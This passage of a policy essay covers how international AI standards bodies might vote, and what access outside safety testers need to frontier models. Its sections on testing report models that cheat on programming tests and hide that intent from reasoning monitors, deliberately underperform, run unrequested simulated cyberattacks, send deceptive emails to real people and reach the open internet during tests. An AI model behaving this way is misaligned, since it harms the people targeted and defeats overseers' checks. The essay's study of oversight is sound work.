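Trager expects both states to join, especially if their trading partners do. China looks easier to attract. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how Chinese diplomats have campaigned for AI governance, including at a UN meeting that May. A permanent seat would give China a say over American developers that it now lacks. But experts in China suspect that the two countries distrust each other too much to agree on bold new principles, according to *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* (Hindustan Times).

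The United States has less to gain from a permanent seat. Most of the leading developers are American, so it can already regulate them without other governments' consent. It could also create its own standards body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, report that in July 2026 the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, like the one Demis Hassabis had just published. If an American agency supervised such a body the way the SEC supervises FINRA, the agency could reject the biological-weapons ban, and no other government would have a vote.

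American developers might still want their government to join an international body. Membership would make their products easier to sell abroad, and common rules would reduce their fear that a Chinese competitor could ignore a limit they had to follow.

### Starting without the United States and China

If the United States and China refuse, Trager would start without them. A founding group might include European countries, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states. Some of these are large markets for AI, and others supply parts or money that its developers need. American and Chinese companies would then have to follow the group's standards or risk losing access to its markets, parts and money.

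In the example, the United States would have no vote and the ban would pass. The American developer could not sell its model to banks in Frankfurt or Mumbai unless the United States enacted the ban. If those sales were worth more to the developer than the model's most dangerous abilities, it would have a reason to remove those abilities and lobby Washington for the law. But if the United States refused to enact it, the developer could keep offering the model at home, and a pathogen made with its help could still reach Frankfurt.

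Members would find it harder to use their own supplies as leverage. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and a Taiwanese company makes them. Taiwan could do enormous damage to American developers by stopping deliveries, but it would be very unlikely to do so because it relies on American support against China. South Korea and Japan also depend on the United States for their defence.

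The coalition could not threaten to withhold the most advanced Dutch lithography machines from China, because the Netherlands already does so. China's AI firms still depend on American chips, and Hindustan Times reports that Chinese analysts privately admit losing them would hurt badly. But the United States controls those exports and, in this case, would be outside the coalition. Trade pressure on China would therefore work much better if the United States were a member, while pressure on the United States would have to rely mostly on customers.

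The United States can also withhold AI from its allies. In June 2026 Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The G7 then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. A government hoping to become a trusted partner would be reluctant to vote to list the United States.

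#### A veto from outside

A consensus rule would make such a coalition easy to disrupt from outside. If each founding member could block the ban, Washington would need to persuade only one of them, and it has already pressured individual supporters of the charge on shipping emissions. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have to persuade 11 members of a 30-member coalition. A coalition that wanted to act without the two leading powers would therefore have good reason not to copy the consensus rule that Trager suggests for a body that includes them.

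The coalition could also adopt the ban before offering the United States and China permanent seats. Neither country could then repeal it alone after joining. Knowing this, they might demand its removal as a condition of joining, but the other members could at least ask for something in return.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, may try to build something similar through the G20. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes his plan for a "pact" on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. A senior figure who knows about the discussions compared it to a coalition of the willing. But according to the report, Burnham would need American and Chinese approval, and the American government resists international regulation. Burnham will have to choose between a pact that needs both states' approval, which would give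 each a veto, and a coalition of the willing that could adopt the biological-weapons ban without them.

### Agreeing in advance when to slow down

Shlomit Wagman accepts that the United States and China will not trust each other, and proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) that they leave aside broad principles and agree only on how to avoid catastrophe. Wagman, who formerly headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired FATF's risk group, had already drawn on her work against terrorist financing in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026).

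They would agree on warning signs and on which work to slow or pause if one appeared before safeguards were ready. They would not negotiate how fast AI should develop. Warning signs could include a sharp rise in a model's biological or cyber capabilities, or in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. The pause would have to start before the dangerous capability arrived, because intervention afterwards might be too late.

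Wagman argues that restraint makes sense for a state only if it is confident enough that its rival is also holding back. A little algebra shows how confident. Suppose a state gains *b* by holding back when its rival does the same, and loses *c* by holding back when its rival does not. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or when

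*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If being left behind is four times as bad as mutual restraint is good, each state must be more than 80 per cent sure that the other will comply before it restrains itself. Wagman wants to make cheating easier to detect, which would let each state be more confident that the other was complying, and to punish it more heavily, which would give both a stronger reason to comply.

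This design moves a state's veto to the negotiation stage. The United States can refuse to include any warning sign that would affect its developers, but once it has signed, the pause can begin without its consent. In the example, it might agree in 2027 that a developer must hold back any model that doubles a beginner's chance of completing a key step in making a pathogen. If a model did so in 2028, the duty to pause would already exist. Governments may find it easier to accept such a limit while they do not know whose model will reach it first.

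Someone would still have to decide whether the model had reached the limit. If only American officials could test it, they could keep it under the limit by reporting that it had raised a beginner's chances by 90 per cent instead of 100. That would move the veto from the people who write the rule to the people who measure the model.

The plan also covers less than a standards body would. An agreement between the two states would not bind a developer in France or the Gulf, and other governments would have no say in choosing the warning signs.

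### Dividing the votes in other ways

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposed a body in which states and private organisations would vote. Together the states would have twice as many votes as the non-state members. Each state's share would depend on how many of its companies had sufficiently powerful AI models, with a minimum of one vote.

Suppose ten companies qualify, six of them American, three Chinese and one French, and each has one vote. The states then share 20 votes, with 12 for the United States, 6 for China and 2 for France. The American government and American companies together control 18 of the 30 votes.

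| Rule for adopting the ban | United States opposes alone | China opposes alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than half (16 votes) | Passes with 18 votes | Passes with 24 |
| Two thirds (20 votes) | Fails with 18 votes | Passes with 24 |

Under the two-thirds rule, the United States would have a veto and China would not, even if all three Chinese companies voted with their government, so China would have little reason to join. Under simple majority voting, the American government would need three of its six companies to vote with it to force a tie, which would defeat the ban. At least one of the six has a model that the ban would stop, and the others might worry about their own next models. But if the companies preferred a common safety rule, they could help outvote their own government. SCSP would add peer reviews like FATF's, and members that broke the rules would face consequences in the market.

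#### Three groups of states

Kristina Fort's 2024 paper, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*, compares three groups of states that could work on standards through their public testing institutes. The smallest consists of the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI that ten countries and the EU made at a summit in May 2024. The second adds China to the United States and other signatories. The third is open to all countries.

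The choice of member countries determines which governments can block a proposal from inside the body. The United States signed the Seoul Declaration and China did not, so if the signatories decided by consensus, the United States could block the biological-weapons ban but China could not. If China were included, either country could block it. A worldwide body could outvote both if it decided by majority, but its members would probably insist on consensus for anything this sensitive, which would give nearly two hundred governments a veto.

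Fort suggests that the three groups could work in parallel. Supporters of the ban who lost in one group could then try another, and an opponent could argue that the ban belonged in the widest and slowest one. In any of the three, the institutes could only recommend a text. SC 42 could turn that text into a voluntary standard, but governments would have to pass the ban.

#### A veto for ethical questions only

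Governments could also keep a veto over basic ethical standards and leave technical ones to a vote of experts. No state could then use a trade dispute to hold up a test method.

Governments would decide on the biological-weapons ban, so the United States could block it. The experts could still adopt a standard test of how much a model helps with biological weapons, and other countries could use that test in their own laws. But the distinction between a measurement and a limit is not always clear. If the experts decided that "serious help" began when a model doubled a beginner's chance of success, a government could object that they had set a limit under the name of a measurement. States can already make a similar argument in ITU-T.

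#### Seats for civil society and citizens

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies responsibly harvested wood, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. Trager and colleagues cite it as a model for preventing an industry from capturing the body that sets its standards.

An AI body could have equal chambers for governments, developers and civil society. If decisions needed only a majority of all votes, civil society and most governments could pass the biological-weapons ban over the objections of the United States and every developer. Requiring a majority in each chamber would be meant to give the public a voice, but it would also give developers a collective veto, which they do not have in ISO. In a chamber of six companies, three could stop the ban.

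Citizens chosen by lot could fill some of the civil society seats. They would have no product to protect or ally to please, and they bear the risk that a ban is meant to reduce. But they would depend on experts, many of them developers' employees, to explain how a model could help someone make a pathogen. A veto would let them block weak standards but not make a government enforce strong ones.

#### The United Nations standards exchange

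*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body on AI, recommended an exchange that would bring together standards organisations, technology companies, civil society and scientists. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, discuss their quality and identify gaps. The report did not address voting.

The exchange would not adopt standards, so the United States could not veto the biological-weapons ban there. The exchange could still help the ban's supporters. If the register contained five tests for help with biological weapons but no limit on how much help a model may give, a government could cite that gap when proposing a limit elsewhere.

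## What access safety tests need, and who can withhold it

Suppose a standard requires a laboratory to measure how much an AI model helps a beginner make a pathogen. If the laboratory tests the public chatbot, it will mostly measure how often the chatbot refuses to answer. To measure how much help the model could give, the laboratory needs a version that does not refuse, and usually only the developer can supply one. The developer can decline, and its home state (the state whose law governs it) can forbid it to supply that version.

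### Six kinds of access

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its internals include the signals it computes with those weights as it runs.

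| Access | A test it makes possible | What the tester still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often a released chatbot refuses harmful requests in ten languages | What the model can do once someone gets past its safeguards |
| Early access before release | Whether a new model can complete a simulated cyberattack, while the developer can still delay it | Whether the released version will behave the same way |
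| A version without safeguards | How much the model knows about making a pathogen | How hard it is to get past the safeguards |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model cheated to pass a test | Whether it also reasoned in ways the trace leaves out |
| Weights and internals | Whether further training brings out an ability the model had hidden | Why the model came to behave this way |
| Training records and staff | Whether the developer trained the model on the test's questions | Anything missing from the records |

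Developers can set the timing and depth of a tester's access separately. A tester might get a model three weeks before release but with every filter on, or get the reasoning traces of a model that has been on sale for months.

Researchers often call access to a model's inputs and outputs black-box access, and access to its weights white-box access, with grey-box access in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers records such as training data, source code and logs. It also puts model versions that do not refuse requests in this category, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats them as a form of black-box access. A standard that required only "black-box access" could therefore let a developer keep its safeguards on.

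Limits on the number of requests can also cause a test to miss dangerous answers. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving a dangerous answer on each attempt. A tester who can make only 50 attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.99⁵⁰). With 500 attempts, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

Some of the most capable models have no public interface that testers could use if the developer refused them access. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. It was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing.

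#### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why testers ask for a version with fewer safeguards. Before the model's release, AISI ran it in simulations with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

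In UK government tests, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the technology news site The Next Web (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Nobody had asked either model to attack the targets.

With the classifiers on, some of these runs might have ended early, and AISI would have learnt more about the classifiers than about the model. But the 29.2 per cent figure does not show how often the released version, with its classifiers on, would complete an attack. A tester would need to run both versions to estimate that.

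### How access changes the result

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared testers with different access to the same model. Anthropic researchers secretly trained a model to give answers that automated graders would score highly, even when people would find those answers worse. They then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

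The result depends on the one team that had less access, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The experiment also cannot show how much the weights helped apart from the training data, because each successful team had both.

There is better data on access to reasoning traces. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that had learnt to cheat on programming tasks, for example by ending a program before the tests could run. A second model caught 60 per cent of the cheating when it could see only the first model's actions, and 95 per cent when it could also read that model's reasoning.

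Testers cannot count on traces staying this informative. When the researchers penalised the model for revealing its intention to cheat, it learnt to cheat without revealing that intention. OpenAI reported in 2026 that models of Astra's class could evade its monitoring of reasoning traces, although the evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told them to try. Testers who receive traces therefore also need to know how the developer trained the model, because training that penalised suspicious reasoning would make a clean trace less reassuring.

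Changing a model can reveal abilities that questioning it misses. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven ways of getting models to reveal dangerous knowledge. Five changed only the text the model received, and six changed its weights or internal signals. Some of the models had undergone processes meant to remove that knowledge, but as few as 16 steps of further training could bring it back. A tester who could only send the model text might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

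Even with full access, testers may not catch a model that deliberately underperforms. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that compared ten detection methods. One group of researchers prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another group tried to identify those models. Questioning failed because the underperformers imitated weaker models well. Methods that examined the internals of the models were more promising but still unreliable. Further training on a single correct example could bring out the hidden abilities, but further training sometimes also improved honest models, so it could raise false alarms.

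Test results also depend on how much computing power the tester can use. In a 2026 study of seven models on simulated cyberattacks, AISI found that letting them process 100 million tokens, or chunks of text, instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59 per cent. A tester with a small budget could greatly underestimate how dangerous a model would be in the hands of a well-funded attacker.

The tests are therefore better evidence of danger than of safety. If a tester gets a dangerous answer through the public interface, the danger is real, whether or not the tester could also examine the weights. If the tester gets none, the model may be safe, or the tester may have had too little access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish reliability.

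### What evaluators receive today

Outside testers mostly depend on agreements that developers can refuse. AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. By June 2026, its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had been testing Anthropic's models for nearly two years, also through voluntary cooperation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that AISI has no direct regulatory powers. If a developer offers either institute two weeks with a filtered model, the institute can request more access but cannot require it.

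Evaluators often get little time for testing. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the access one developer gave its outside evaluators, including AISI and CAISI. The longest continuous access any of them received before a release was between two and three weeks. Some of this access came with the usual filters and some without.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the British evaluator Apollo Research received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release. The model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's real tendencies, and declined to give a formal assessment. Evaluators can therefore withhold an assessment too, but Anthropic still released the model on schedule.

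In 2025, OpenAI gave METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, deeper access to GPT-5, letting it read the model's reasoning traces and answering a list of questions about training. The traces were useful because one contained a guess that METR had set the test. In return, METR agreed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff would review and approve its report. Such a review can protect real secrets, but it also lets the company block publication.

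Some evaluators named in system cards do not publish their own reports, so readers may see only the developer's account of their findings. Transformer reports that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only weak evidence that AISI is the better tester, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

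AISI's annual budget is almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The testing guidance that the international network of institutes published in July 2026 leaves out attacks on safeguards, according to Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

#### Embedded evaluators

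In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could learn things that a tester with two weeks of login access would miss, such as whether staff had seen a dangerous ability during training and trained the model to hide it.

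American bank regulators similarly keep examiners at permanent desks in the largest banks. A bank cannot send its examiner away after an unwelcome finding, because the law gives the examiner access. Embedded AI evaluators depend only on the developer's promise of access. A contract could make that access more secure by setting how long it lasts, guaranteeing that it covers particular records, and letting evaluators publish without the developer's approval.

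### June 2026: Washington cuts off foreign users

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter.

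The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | The department exempts selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
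| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

#### The reason and the legal basis

The trouble began when Amazon researchers reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some made by competitors, and found that they could do the same things.

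If those tests were sound, the order did little to keep the abilities described in the report away from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge the dispute. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong.

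The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out two legal grounds for the order: a 2018 law on controlling new technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the model's reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but that nobody had used the export rule before to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

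The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three earlier opinions, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Most foreign testers use models remotely, so if the department's new reading is right, it can stop a test in London by barring remote access to the model.

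#### What the order did to testers

AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Once the order took effect, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let AISI's British staff keep using the model. The order also covered cyber defenders at international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The interruption was short, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July. But other institutes had seen how suddenly they could lose access to a model. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at a July meeting in Seoul called for earlier information from the US government before any similar action.

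American testers had better access after the dispute. The letter of 26 June recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then promised to give designated US agencies its most capable models before release, along with staff to help and computing power for their tests. It made no similar promise to foreign governments.

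In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited the release of its next models to a small group of partners. Both companies disliked this case-by-case treatment and wanted a fixed procedure, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Trump had signed an order on 2 June that provided for voluntary vetting, but Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that the resulting framework was still unpublished.

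### Mythos 5.1: a developer's refusal or a state's?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. Comparable American organisations did receive it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI later said in a published letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

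By late September, the White House seemed to be behind a wider restriction. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get either company's new models. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told both companies to withhold the models until American authorities judged them secure.

The administration changed course in October after British lobbying, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When reporters asked how long this would last, he said a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test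 latest AI models, minister says*.

It is unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, which suggests that the American government had not yet ordered all developers to keep models from the British. Anthropic may have decided on its own or followed a request that applied only to its model. Either way, AISI could not compel the company or the American government to provide access.

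TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who says an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee between Britain and the US would make a sudden refusal more embarrassing for Washington, but AISI would still depend on Washington, which could withdraw from the agreement.

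### Who can compel access

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to demand access. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

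This power covers only models that a developer places on the EU market, so a model still in training, or one that only American partners can use, may fall outside it. If the US government barred a developer from sharing a model that the Commission had demanded, the developer would have to break American law, pay a European fine or take the model off the European market. Withdrawing the model would protect Europeans from some of its uses, but European testers would learn nothing about it.

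The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained access to Mythos 5 through months of talks with Anthropic and began testing it in September 2026. At that point, it still did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin. President Biden used emergency industrial powers in a 2023 order to require developers to share their safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 the US government could therefore stop foreigners from using a model more easily than require an American agency to test every new one.

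American states have focused on disclosure. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. It does not give state officials the right to test models. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. An audit requirement would add an outside check, but an audit, like one for ISO/IEC 42001, would not necessarily include testing the model.

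China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to cooperate with official inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and provide any necessary technical support. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Officials can also pressure companies informally. Lee and Hedlin report that two Chinese agencies have sent people to AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

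Some Chinese agencies have trouble using this authority because they lack the necessary skills. Many of the people with those skills work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its records. Britain has a skilled institute, but the institute has no legal power.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, examined 24 countries and found that most were weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. It relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential testing.

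No international body can compel access to an AI model. Even if ISO and IEC publish the test method that Singapore has proposed, they cannot make a developer submit to it. AI testers have no treaty right similar to the one that lets nuclear inspectors enter foreign plants.

### Why developers limit access, and the replies

Developers reasonably worry about theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards. Each additional laboratory that holds the weights gives thieves another place to attack. Reasoning traces are valuable too, because a competitor could use them to train its own model.

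Testers can usually examine a model's weights without taking a copy. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let an approved tester examine them there, on a machine that has no internet connection and records every command. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (RUSI, 2026) describes a taskforce that RUSI, a British defence think tank, set up to bring developers, evaluators and security specialists together. RUSI consulted 39 experts, some from leading developers, and drew up a matrix that relates types of access to their security risks. If precautions matched the risks, testers could run a low-risk test of a model's refusals without the security needed for access to its full weights.

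Testing can also do harm by accident, especially when a model without safeguards can act on its own. In July 2026, AISI found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 actions meant to compromise real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, including sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

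This incident is a good argument for better test facilities. AISI has since tightened its security and says that work remains. The incident does little to support leaving tests to developers, because Anthropic has reviewed four incidents in which its own models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

Developers object to sharing training records mainly because the records can reveal trade secrets. A list of data sources or a description of a training method could save a competitor months of work. A confidentiality agreement can prevent a tester from passing this information on, but everyone else must then trust a conclusion they cannot check. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which details are secret, so that the developer cannot later declare an embarrassing result confidential.

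Some resistance is more about politics than security. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Foreign institutes that depend on early access could then seem to be trying to govern American technology from abroad.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. Government testers can also draw on secret information about attackers that a developer may not have, one reason AISI gave in 2024 for state testing. Excluding British testers could therefore leave undetected flaws in a model that Americans use.

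## Whether restricted access limits what a standard can require

If developers and their home states can turn testers away, they may also be able to decide what a standard can usefully require. The argument is that a requirement is enforceable only if someone can check compliance, and many checks on advanced models need non-public access. Because developers and their home states control that access, they would have a practical veto over every requirement that depends on it.

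### Testing the argument

The first step is too strong, because companies obey many rules that nobody routinely checks. Suppose a developer declares that its model gave no real help in a biology test, and a court later obtains records showing that it did. The developer could face a fine or damages, and an employee who knew the truth could report it sooner. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one way to verify what developers do, but warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Fear of later exposure is also a poor safeguard against a pandemic, because the truth might come out only after the harm.

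Whether a check needs non-public access depends on the requirement. Public access is enough to see whether a developer has published a safety plan, and sometimes to expose a weakness in a model. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that an evaluation found the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make biological weapons. But checking a limit on what a closed model can do without its safeguards, or before its release, requires non-public access. These limits matter most for the gravest risks.

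Developers and their home states control access to most leading models. The main exceptions are models that anyone can download and models on the European market, which the European Commission can demand to examine. Governments may be narrowing both exceptions. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls the American use of export controls a de facto licensing regime and says China is moving to keep its most capable models closed and restricted to approved users.

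The effect of restricted access depends on who has the burden of proof. If a tester has to show that a model is dangerous, the developer can prevent this by refusing access. But refusing access leaves the developer without a certificate if it has to show that its model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the researchers Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

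A missing certificate hurts only if laws or customers require one. Such a requirement made a large difference in American audit regulation. Since 2002 a US board, the PCAOB, has had the power to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, but for years China would not let it inspect auditors there. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would bar companies from the exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. China let the inspectors in in 2022, and they found serious deficiencies in most of the audits they first examined.

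China gave up its practical veto when its companies stood to lose access to American investors. A small country has much less leverage. If it banned an uncertified American model, it would lose access to the model, and the developer might hardly be affected.

### Writing a test, validating it and applying it

Experts can write a test method without access to any leading closed model. They need testing experience, which they can get from models that anyone can download.

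Validating the method is harder because testers must show that different laboratories get similar results and that the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones. They need some of the most capable models for this, though last year's versions may be good enough. They don't need all of them, so if one developer refuses, another can lend its model.

To check a particular developer, however, the tester needs that developer's new model, before release, every time. No other model will do.

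A single developer can therefore do little to block a method, but it can do a lot to keep anyone from applying that method to its own model. SC 42 could publish a sound test for biological dangers with the help of two or three developers, and the other developers could still prevent anyone from using it on their models. The test might also work less well on those models, for example if one had learnt to hide its abilities in a way that the cooperating developers' models had not.

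### Ways round the limit

| Route | What it can confirm | What it misses | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | That a method gives similar results in different laboratories | What newer closed models can do | Joint tests by the network of institutes |
| Accredited auditors | That a developer's model and records support its claims | Skilful deception and later changes | A few early reviews |
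| Mutual recognition | That another country's institute tested the model | Pressure on that institute from its own government | Joint tests, with no duty to accept the results |
| Assessing laws | That developers have a legal duty | Whether they obey it | FATF's reviews, in another field |
| Reports from computing providers | How much computing power a customer used | What the resulting model can do | No known full-scale trial |
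| Low-disclosure verification | A narrow claim, such as which model is running | Hidden data centres and badly designed tests | Pilots under way |

#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards with further training and test it without permission. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap may have changed since, and it would probably grow if China closed its most capable models.

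Open-weight models lag closed ones by a few months, which hardly matters for a standard that takes three years to write. By the time SC 42 published it, open-weight models would probably have overtaken the closed models that existed when work began. But the lag matters a great deal for a closed model that is about to be released, because tests on older models cannot show whether it has gained a new ability.

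#### Accredited auditors

Companies already show financial auditors records that the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts similarly examine an AI developer's models, records and staff, and publish their conclusions without the confidential information behind them.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. One of the first audits at this level, according to the paper, was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor's verdict therefore still depends partly on the company's honesty.

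An accurate audit can also mislead. A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and a more dangerous internal model that the auditor never examined. The developer may also loosen a filter or give a model a new tool the week after the audit. The paper recommends auditing the whole company and letting each conclusion expire when the facts behind it change.

Auditors who depend on developers for fees have a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends rules to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. It also recommends a body, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A government would approve the body's standards.

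Developers would also need a reason to let auditors in. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that private bodies authorised by government certify developers who opt in, and that certified developers be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. This could persuade a developer that fears lawsuits more than scrutiny. It would also leave some victims with nobody to sue, so certification would have to prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits does.

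#### Mutual recognition

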